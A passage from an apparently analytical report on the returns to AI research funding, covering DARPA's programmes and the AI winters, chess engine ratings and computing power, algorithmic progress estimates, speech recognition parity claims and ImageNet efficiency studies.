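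Lighthill's point about credit is hard to dismiss, because AI has often borrowed from neighbouring fields. The National Research Council itself notes that the most effective speech recognisers relied on methods from mathematics and statistics. AI's return on its funding looks poor if those gains are credited to statistics, but much better if AI gets the credit for applying the methods. Comparing funding with results cannot settle which field should get the credit.

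The survey also led the US Department of Defense to set up a panel, which included leading AI researchers, to assess DARPA's programme. The panel raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money from robotics to work with a direct military purpose, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute because it had committed heavily to robots.

In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a history of AI's booms and busts, Garvey (2018) traces the first AI winter to promises that researchers could not keep. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later said that researchers who had promised DARPA too much in one proposal felt unable to promise less in the next. He recalled contracts worth $2 million a year shrinking to almost nothing.

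Disappointment with AI's results only partly explains the decline in funding. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. Congress repealed it the following year, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. DARPA's total budget, not just its spending on AI, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 after adjusting for inflation.

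Accounts also differ on how deep the cuts were. The National Research Council finds that funding for the three main university centres did not "even diminish much" after 1969, although DARPA demanded more reports and more tangible results. Roland and Shiman describe a harsher period from 1975, when George Heilmeier became DARPA's director. He held the computing office's budget flat, cut speech research sharply, and asked how each proposal's success would be measured. In the early 1970s about 60 per cent of the office's money had gone to basic research and 40 per cent to applied work, and under Heilmeier those shares roughly reversed. These accounts are compatible with Moravec's memory if a few projects lost almost all their funding while the total fell less. At least in America, the government changed what it funded during the first winter as much as it cut spending.

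### Japan's challenge and America's reply

Government funding for AI returned on a larger scale in the 1980s, again justified by what AI might become. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for new computers and AI software. Garvey puts its funding at $500 million. The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum praised the project at its launch in Tokyo, then went home and warned that it threatened America's economic position. Western governments responded with their own programmes: Strategic Computing in America, the $500 million Alvey project in Britain and the $1.5 billion European programme ESPRIT.

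By 1993 the Fifth Generation project had not given Japan the lead in computing. Roland and Shiman report that it contributed significantly to the country's computing infrastructure, but that America's lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. American computer scientists called the project a failure. Garvey replies that they had judged it against a threat they had largely invented. The Japanese had organised it around basic research, with no plans for commercial products, so market dominance is a poor measure of whether it met its goals. But it fell well short of its planners' hope of supplying the Japanese society of the 1990s with intelligent computers.

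Through Strategic Computing, DARPA wanted to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together until they combined into machine intelligence. To show the military how it could use the results, DARPA chose three applications: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

| Goal | Outcome by the end of the programme |
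|---|---|
| General machine intelligence | Not achieved |
| Driverless land vehicle | DARPA cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon University continued with research vehicles |
| Pilot's assistant | DARPA cancelled it after it had yielded some useful components |
| Naval battle management | The Navy received two working planning and analysis systems |
| Speech and language understanding | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
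| General-purpose expert system | Not achieved |
| Computer vision | Useful components, but no reliable general method |
| Parallel computers | Large gains in speed, though the machines were hard to program |

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. DARPA hoped for one that could be adapted to any subject, but its researchers could not combine the necessary methods in a single program. Vision researchers had similar difficulty turning millions of data points into a coherent picture. Without adequate vision, the driverless vehicle could not do what DARPA had planned.

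Returns are hard to estimate when a system needs every component to work. Progress on most of the components may produce nothing usable, and solving the last problem can suddenly make all the earlier work useful. The return on the billion dollars looks low if one counts finished systems and considerably higher if one counts components.

The programme's defenders could cite DART, software for planning military transport. Planners had needed days or weeks to schedule a large deployment, and the software aimed to cut this to hours. American forces used it in 1990 to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that its contribution to the Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but they give no calculation to support it. Even if true, the claim covers only the programme's spending on AI, not its spending on chips and computers.

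Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed as a coordinated attempt to build intelligent machines but probably spent its money as well as any government research effort. DARPA accepted high risks, and perhaps 85 per cent of its projects failed. Because it depended on a few large successes, a list of failed projects is weak evidence of a poor return. However, DARPA did not invite closer scrutiny. It let the programme fade from view and moved on to high-performance computing, and Congress never demanded an accounting.

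### The second winter

Douglas and Verstyuk date the second AI winter from 1987, but federal spending does not show a fall in that year or the next.

| Federal AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Strategic Computing | 57 | 94 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| With Strategic Computing | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

The total rose 2.6-fold in four years, or about 2.3-fold after inflation. At first, the downturn was mainly commercial. Several companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, McCarthy's programming language for AI, and that market collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations became good enough. Expert systems also disappointed many buyers because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make them obsolete.

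Government support then weakened for several reasons. Strategic Computing lost more than its share in the general budget cuts of 1986 and 1987 because President Reagan shielded missile defence. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, cut AI funding because he believed expert systems showed little promise. His successor, Barry Boehm, restored the funding around 1990, but DARPA's budget for basic information science, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

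Disappointing results thus contributed more directly to the second winter than to the first. But neither winter began with a finding that research was producing less per dollar. Funders compared results with forecasts, and a field can fall far short of an extravagant forecast while its productivity is constant or rising. The dates of the winters are therefore poor evidence of diminishing returns.

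### The same spending forty years later

In 1999 the National Research Council called the returns on public investment in AI "clearly enormous". It based this judgement on a list of useful results, not a calculated rate of return, and conceded that the benefits are difficult to measure. ALPAC, a committee of the same organisation, had judged AI research harshly in 1966.

Lisp is among the clearest examples of AI research with a lasting influence on computing. McCarthy developed it around 1958 because existing programming tools were awkward for logic. To work well, Lisp had to manage the computer's memory automatically, and this influenced many later languages, including Java, which programmers adopted widely in the 1990s. Work on Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, led to STRIPS, a method for working out a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. STRIPS remained in use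 after the Shakey project ended and its funders lost interest.

Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, produced benefits sooner. But it was Project MAC's main purpose, and AI was only one of the project's activities. Its success is therefore a stronger argument for ARPA's computing budget as a whole than for the third that went to AI.

The assessed return on expert systems depends heavily on the date of the assessment. In 1965 researchers at Stanford began DENDRAL, an expert system that deduced the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. It took almost ten years to develop, so a review in 1975 would have found a specialised tool for chemists. By the late 1990s, the North American market for expert systems was about $250 million a year. That was less than the $274 million of federal spending on AI in 1988 alone, and it represents sales rather than profits.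 However, it excludes AI methods embedded in other products.

Such delays occurred partly because some useful ideas could not be applied until computers improved. Roland and Shiman put the speed of machines in the late 1970s at about 20 million operations per second, and blame a lack of computing power for many of the failed early predictions. When the chip industry supplied that power, old AI research became more valuable at no further cost to its original funders.

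A late benefit is also worth less than an early one. At an interest rate of 3 per cent above inflation, a dollar of benefit after forty years is worth 31 cents at the start, and at 7 per cent it is worth 7 cents. At the higher rate, research that pays off only after forty years must return about 15 times its cost to break even. Lisp, which began with little money, may well have done so, but it is much less obvious that every later programme did.

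Long delays between research and its use also bias comparisons between generations of research. The Logic Theorist and Lisp came from the cheapest years, but they are weak evidence that returns have fallen steeply since. People have had longer to find uses for results from the 1950s than for those from the 1980s, and historians remember successes better than failures. A fair comparison would judge each programme after the same interval and include failed work, but the surviving accounts do not allow this.

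### Gaps in the spending record

No continuous series of AI spending exists for these decades. ALPAC's total covers only translation up to 1965, and each agency decided what to include. The federal figures above cover five years. In between, much of the money was part of larger budgets, as at Project MAC. By the 1990s DARPA had spread its AI research over several programmes with other names. None of these figures include private research at companies such as IBM and Bell Laboratories.

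Roland had to file a freedom-of-information request to learn that Strategic Computing had cost $1,000,417,775.68. Even that total is uncertain, because money for secret projects had passed in and out of the same budget. The best assurance he could get was a former official's estimate that the two flows had roughly cancelled out.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has compiled a series on government-funded AI research from 13 agencies in eight countries for 2001 to 2019. The series begins eight years after Strategic Computing ended, so connecting it to the American figures of the 1980s would require guesswork about the years between. It also excludes companies' spending on their own research, which had become an important part of the field's investment by 2019.

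## Computer chess and other long-measured algorithms

The government programmes left patchy records of what their money achieved. Computer chess has a much better record, because the rules have stayed the same and every game produces a result. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) gives a yearly series from 1985 to 2023. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) extends the record back to 1957 using games between computers and people.

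### How chess ratings work

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A gap of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, meaning the stronger player should score ten points for every point the weaker one scores, with a draw counting as half a point each. In general, the odds are 10^(gap/400) to 1, so a gap of 100 points gives about 1.8 to 1 and a gap of 200 gives about 3.2 to 1.

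Only the differences between chess ratings are meaningful, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predicted results. Ratings are also comparable only between players who have played each other or have shared opponents, so comparisons between people and programs are rough. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one rating list on which all the top programs dropped by around 200 points at the start of 2012. The list's compilers had probably changed their method, since the programs had not become worse.

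### From Bernstein's program to Stockfish

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Better programs skip unpromising moves, but the number of positions they evaluate still grows exponentially with search depth.

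In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program played complete games of chess on an IBM 704 mainframe, at the level of a novice. Ten years later MacHack IV became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. By about 1980 the best programs were rated around 2,000.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It had 480 specialised processors and examined 200 million positions per second. Winning one match did not prove that it was the stronger player, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates computers overtaking the best human players to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on a Swedish rating list. The highest human rating was then Kasparov's 2,851. The Swedish testers were using ordinary desktop computers at about that time. By July 2021 the open-source program Stockfish 13 was rated 3,547, 665 points above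 the human record that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. If the two scales matched exactly, that gap would imply odds of about 46 to 1 in Stockfish's favour.

Two of the later advances came from neural networks, programs that learn from examples. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used more of its computing power to evaluate each position and less to search deeply. It later beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, but DeepMind did not release it, so the independent lists do not rate it. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, NNUE, to evaluate positions. The Chess Programming Wiki reports tests with 40,000 games in which Stockfish's strength rose sharply after this change.

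### How much came from faster computers

Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in chess by the number of positions a program examined per second. Between 1957 and 2019, computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, or about a hundred-millionfold, while ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. They fitted a straight line relating 31 programs' ratings to the logarithm of their computing power, and did the same for four other uses of computers.

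| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30–0.36 °F less error | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

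In every field, steady gains in output required exponential growth in computing power. The percentages show how closely output followed computing power, not how much of the progress computing power caused. Programmers improved their methods in the same years that computers became faster, so a straight-line fit counts much of that improvement as an effect of faster computers. Before calculating the percentage for oil, Thompson and colleagues also removed a downward trend that occurred because the easiest wells were already gone.

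Thompson and colleagues ran a stricter test by comparing changes in computing power with changes in output. For chess, the gain from ten times the computing power fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained only 3 per cent of the variation. For Go, the gain was still 209 points, and computing power explained 24 per cent of the variation. This test may be too strict, since programmers can take years to make full use of new hardware. They base their causal claim mainly on engineers' own experiments, such as running a weather model for longer to see whether the forecast improves.

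The team that built Deep Blue made a more direct estimate, that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. At the historical growth rate of computing power, this would account for 28 of the 37.6 points gained per year, or about three-quarters. Grace puts hardware's share at about half but calls the evidence very noisy. Computing power was clearly a major cause of progress, but 88 per cent is probably too high an estimate of its share.

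Better software also made a large difference. Thompson and colleagues cite a calculation that a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, several years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer.

The return looks different again when measured against money. The cost of chess computers peaked with Deep Blue and has fallen since, while ratings kept rising. As elsewhere in AI, much of the saving came from the chip industry's research. For Go, the cost peaked later and much higher. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, though they had to guess how the two machines' processors compared.

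### One speed rule, three kinds of return

Erdil and colleagues equate 99 rating points with a doubling of speed because of a rule from the Stockfish project, which converts rating gains into efficiency:

efficiency factor = exp(rating gap / 143)

The rule also works in the other direction, to show what faster computers buy.

| Speed | Total rating gain | Points per extra unit of speed, latest doubling | Odds against the original |
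|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 1.0 |
| 2 | 99 | 99 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 198 | 50 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 297 | 25 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 396 | 12 | 9.8 |

Each doubling of speed adds the same 99 points but needs twice as much additional computing power as the one before, so the points gained per unit of added computing power halve each time.

The odds of winning lie between these extremes. Multiplying the speed by s adds 143 · ln(s) points, which corresponds to odds of s^0.82 under the Elo formula. One per cent more computing power therefore improves the odds by about 0.82 per cent, a mildly diminishing return.

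Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the ratings themselves and got an exponent of only 0.05. That number has little meaning because it depends on where the rating scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the exponent without changing the result of any game. The exponent for the odds does not have this problem because it depends only on the differences between ratings.

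Even the constant gain per doubling is an approximation. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a copy of the Stockfish project's test data, puts the gain from a 1 per cent increase in speed at 2.10 points in short games but only 1.43 in games with six times as much thinking time. The second figure matches the rule that Erdil and colleagues use, while the first would make a doubling worth about 146 points. A program gains less from extra speed when it already has more time. Grace reports the same pattern in Go, where each doubling of computing power brought a smaller rating gain than the last.

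### Effort and progress at Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate r, the returns to research. They measured output by Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024, which they calculated from 255 ratings with the speed rule. They measured input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers that tests the project's proposed changes.

Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but a statistical fit of the Jones equation gives an r of only 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. In this fit, λ is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31 per cent. β is 0.48, so each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by 28 per cent if effort stays the same.

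The simple division gives a higher figure because it attributes all of the progress to growth in effort. Stockfish would have improved even if the number of tests had stayed constant, and the division would then have made r infinite. The method needs both series to grow at steady rates, but they did not, and λ was too small to make up for that. With an r of 0.825 and tests growing by 23 per cent a year, the fitted equation predicts that efficiency growth will eventually slow to about 19 per cent a year, which would mean that much of the rapid growth in the record was temporary.

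The data give some evidence that testing effort matters. When Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to the first 80 per cent of the record, the remaining 20 per cent was about 16 times as likely under their model as under one in which effort had no effect. They call this evidence weaker than they would like and say that a different model or additional controls could overturn it. They also cannot rule out that progress affected effort. People may run more tests when the project looks promising, which could make the measured effect of testing too high or too low. The estimate of 0.825 is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the data do not establish that progress lags behind effort.

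Tests are also an incomplete measure of effort because they leave out the programmers' time and ideas borrowed from other projects. Grace quotes Robert Houdart as saying that his program Houdini, which led the ratings in 2013, would be much weaker without ideas from Stockfish and another open-source program. Stockfish's developers could have borrowed ideas in the same way.

The speed rule adds uncertainty that the standard error does not include. The project's data cover speed increases of up to 16 per cent, but Erdil and colleagues apply the rule to a decade of progress worth more than six doublings of speed. If a doubling is worth fewer points than the rule assumes, the same rise in rating represents more doublings, and r increases in proportion. The table keeps the rest of their estimate unchanged.

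| Value of doubling the speed | Basis | r |
|---|---|---|
| 146 points | Stockfish, short games | 0.56 |
| 99 points | Stockfish, longer games (used by Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 |
| 73 points | Programs from 1957 to 2019 (Thompson and colleagues) | 1.12 |
| 60 points | The Deep Blue team's estimate | 1.36 |

The last two rows are less suitable for Stockfish because they come from older programs. Even so, reasonable conversions give values of r both above and below 1, so the chess data do not show whether software progress lags behind the effort spent on it.

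### Progress in other algorithms

Chess may be unusual, so Grace also looked at Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, machine learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In most of these areas, the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware. Algorithms therefore supplied between a third and a half of the total gain, counted in doublings of performance.

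These results may overstate typical progress, because people are more likely to report on algorithms that have improved a lot. Grace's data on SAT solvers show how much the choice of problems matters. A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. On 189 problems that appeared in successive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best solving time fell by an average of 35 per cent in two years. At that pace, times would fall by a factor of about 4.5 in seven years. But on one problem that a researcher had picked to illustrate the field's progress, the time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Some of that gain may have come from faster computers.

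In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson reduced this bias by starting from textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each a set of different ways to solve one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. Chess programs did not qualify, because no one can verify that their moves are the best possible.

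Around half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. Another 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, usually because someone had found a way to keep the number of steps from growing exponentially. How much the rest had improved depended heavily on the size of the problem.

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
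|---|---|---|
| One thousand items | 6% | 18% |
| One million items | 15% | 30% |
| One billion items | 28% | 43% |

Faster computers let people tackle larger problems, where a better algorithm saves more computation. Some of an algorithm's benefit therefore appears only after computing power has grown, which makes it hard to divide progress neatly between hardware and algorithms.

Sherry and Thompson also found that progress had slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share was lower in later decades. The remaining improvements may have been harder to find, or researchers may have turned to methods that give approximate answers. Some algorithms had also reached the mathematical limit on how slowly their number of steps can grow with problem size. Without data on research effort, the slowdown cannot show which explanation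 matters most.

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software, including linear programming and reinforcement learning, using the number of authors publishing on each subject as the input. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest way to meet a production target. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and it is more efficient when the system needs less experience to reach a given level.

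| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r, median | r, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |

The intervals are wide because each estimate rests on a single observation, the total improvement over the period. Erdil and colleagues started with a very broad range of possible values for r, centred on 1, and used that observation to narrow it. One observation can't show whether the Jones equation describes the field, and they call their conclusions tentative.

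Only SAT solvers have an interval entirely above 1, and their doubling time is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a study's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. In the competitions that Grace examined, solvers improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year, which would lower the simple ratio of growth rates from 4.2 to between 0.6 and 1.7. The competitions cover a shorter period and different problems, so these figures are no more reliable, but the published interval does not allow for error in the doubling time.

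## Speech and image recognition

Researchers score speech and image recognition by error rates, which cannot fall below zero, so later progress tends to look slow when measured in percentage points. A fall from 20 to 10 per cent and one from 2 to 1 per cent both halve the errors, but the first is ten times as large in percentage points.

In practice, the lowest measurable error rate is usually above zero. The people who prepare the answer key mislabel some pictures and mishear some words, so even a perfect system would sometimes be marked wrong. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the key is wrong 2 per cent of the time and researchers halve the avoidable errors at every step.

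| Step | Avoidable errors | Measured error rate | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18% | 20% | – | – |
| 1 | 9% | 11% | 9 | 45% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 6.5% | 4.5 | 41% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 2.3 | 35% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1 | 26% |

Progress is constant in this example, yet it appears to slow even when measured by relative reductions in the error rate instead of percentage points. Correcting for this requires knowing the lowest achievable error rate, which speech researchers came to disagree about.

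### ARPA's speech programme

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, the head of ARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme. He committed $3 million a year for five years, or roughly $100 million in total at today's prices. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, had also led the ALPAC review of machine translation.

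Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. According to the National Research Council, his advisers reduced this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The system was allowed to get the meaning wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

By 1976 Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, had met these targets. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, worked for both men and women, misunderstood about 5 per cent of what they said and responded about ten times faster than planned. ARPA still dropped the five-year follow-on that Roberts had intended. Nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and some of the agency's managers concluded that the programme had failed. J. C. R. Licklider, a former head of the computing office, thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced an impressive enough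 device. The programme had cost fifteen million dollars and roughly met its specification, but few people could use the kind of system specified.

### Statistics and faster computers

The programme's most valuable result was probably a method that few AI researchers favoured. Most groups tried to give their programs knowledge of grammar and of the subject under discussion. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, relied on probabilities instead. Their program, Dragon, used hidden Markov models, whose theory came from mathematicians outside AI. These models treat speech as a chain of unseen states, such as the sounds of a word. Each state has a probability of leading to the next and of producing a particular signal at the microphone. Dragon searched for the words most likely to have produced the whole recording.

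The Bakers moved to IBM in 1975 and built a recogniser with a 1,000-word vocabulary. It took about an hour to decode one sentence, which is about 700 times too slow for conversation if a sentence takes five seconds to say. Computing power that doubles every two years grows by that factor in 19 years. In 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, released a program for ordinary desktop computers that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Better methods must have contributed, since the vocabulary was 23 times larger, but the product would have been impractical without two decades of progress in chips.

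DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984 and, with the American standards agency, began annual tests in which every participant used the same material. AT&T, Cambridge University and others took part without being DARPA contractors. The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The shared tests helped good techniques spread quickly, although the National Research Council notes that they may also have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried.

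Researchers commonly describe the 2000s as a plateau for conversational speech recognition, which ended when neural networks replaced many of the older statistical methods. A flat error rate alone does not show that returns on investment fell, because progress can also stall when funding shrinks or when researchers need to combine several improvements before the error rate falls.

### Human parity

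*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) claimed that Microsoft's system transcribed telephone calls as accurately as people do. The test recordings came from Switchboard, a set of calls between strangers, and CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. To measure human performance, the researchers sent the recordings through Microsoft's normal transcription service, where one professional transcribes a call and a second corrects the result. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reported a separate test by IBM, in which human transcribers made considerably fewer errors than Microsoft's had.

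| Human word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's measurement | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's measurement | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's transcribers made 16 per cent more errors than IBM's on Switchboard and 66 per cent more on CallHome, so a machine that only matched Microsoft's transcribers would still do worse than IBM's. The IBM team concluded that parity with humans was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. The team also noted that nearly all the available training data resembled Switchboard, so part of the apparent progress came from testing systems on the kind of speech they were trained on.

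Microsoft's researchers accepted in a follow-up, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), that the human error rate is a "moving target". The dispute continued, and *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) cites one later study that revisits parity and another with "Super-Human Performance" in its title. The two human measurements on Switchboard differ by 0.8 points. That gap is large compared with any further improvement in systems already close to human accuracy, so the test is now a poor guide to returns on investment.

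The error rates are also hard to relate to computing power. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the researchers who examined chess, looked at papers on Switchboard, but too few of them reported how much computing they used. Image recognition has much better records.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators held a yearly contest in which programs learned from about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories and then classified new ones. Researchers report either top-1 accuracy, which counts only a program's first guess, or top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right answer among its five best guesses.

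AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet image recognition competition in 2012 with higher accuracy than any earlier system. Neural networks were an old idea, but as late as 2009 researchers found them too slow for large problems. Running neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed to draw images on screens, at first made them 5 to 15 times faster, and by 2012 more than 35 times faster.

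Training AlexNet took two GPUs five or six days, a very small investment for a result that redirected the field. That figure excludes decades of earlier research on neural networks, the labelling of the ImageNet photographs and the development of the chips. Later gains on ImageNet took far more hardware.

| Model | Year | Chips | Training time | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 GPUs | 5–6 days | 10–12 |
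| ResNeXt-101 | 2017 | 8 GPUs | over 10 days | over 80 |
| NoisyStudent | 2019 | about 1,000 TPUs | 6 days | about 6,000 |

TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Because the chips also became faster, computing power grew even more than the number of chip-days.

### Matching AlexNet with less

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI retrained a series of published networks and counted the operations each used before it first matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1 per cent. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. Algorithmic efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while Moore's law would have delivered an 11-fold gain in hardware over the same seven years.

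The figure of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the other 28 added 0.3 points. If training had stopped after 62, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how strongly a network adjusts itself during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold.

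They nevertheless think that 44 is too low. Later designers had tuned their networks for the best final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. The method also starts counting from AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up the systems of 2011. They found a similar doubling time of 17 months for a more demanding target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50.

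The cost of training a network can fall faster than the number of operations required, because computing prices also fall and hardware is used more efficiently. In a public contest to train a network to ResNet-50's accuracy, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year.

Hernandez and Brown also cite figures showing that private funding of AI start-ups, public offerings and acquisitions together grew about fivefold, from $12 billion in 2012 to $63 billion in 2018. Efficiency at AlexNet's level rose 25-fold over the same period. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of investment gives an r of about 2. But most of the money did not go to image recognition, and much of it paid for things other than research, so this is hardly an estimate of returns.

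### Separating compute, data and algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used the published results of many ImageNet models instead of retraining a few. They fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · ln(data)

- S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
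- C is effective compute on a logarithmic scale. It grows with training compute and with better algorithms, which the formula represents by the year.
- D is the same for data, the number of training pictures.
- Compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet.

Because the formula multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either data or computing power limits accuracy. For AlexNet, S(D) is 0.86, so with its data and 2012 algorithms, computing power alone could not raise accuracy above 86 per cent. The next table applies the formula to AlexNet's data.

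| Predicted top-1 accuracy | AlexNet's compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms of 2012 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| Algorithms of 2019 | 76.8% | 83.3% |

Better algorithms add 16.1 points if they come before the extra compute and 8.3 if they come after it. The extra compute adds 14.3 points if it comes first and 6.5 if it comes second. Erdil and Besiroglu divide the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order. The averages are 12.2 points for algorithms and 10.4 for compute.

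Algorithms account for an estimated 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement between actual models. Their share is 65 per cent from AlexNet to ResNet-50. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger 2022 model, it is 42 per cent, with 44 per cent for compute and 15 for data. Compute mattered more in later years, when developers were using much more of it. Better algorithms mostly reduced the amount of compute needed. The estimated reduction in data needed was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

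Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that algorithmic progress halved the compute required every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months multiplies efficiency by about 650. The interval gives a range from 10, for halving every 25 months, to two million, for halving every 4 months. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is within this range.

They attribute part of the difference between the two central estimates to the accuracy target, because algorithms seem to improve faster when the target is closer to the limit of what older methods could reach. In their model, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy, every 6.7 months for 80 per cent and in less than one month for 88 per cent. Older methods could barely reach 88 per cent with any amount of compute, so the saving at that level is almost unlimited.

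The formula also assumes that algorithms improved at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had too few models to estimate separate rates for different years, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. Their study therefore cannot show whether algorithmic progress in vision slowed.

### Counting authors

Erdil and colleagues used the nine-month figure to estimate r, the returns to research, for computer vision. Their median estimate is 1.44, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.82 to 2.42. Taken at face value, this estimate means that efficiency probably grew faster than research effort.

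As the input, the researchers counted everyone who had written a paper that OpenAlex, a public database, labels as both computer vision and deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. The count is narrow and started from a low base, and many of the newcomers had probably already worked on vision using other methods.

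The last column of the table shows what r would be for a broader count of everyone working on vision, using an invented doubling time of three years.

| Time for efficiency to double | r if authors double every 13 months | r if authors double every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| 9 months | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 16 months | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 25 months | 0.5 | 1.4 |

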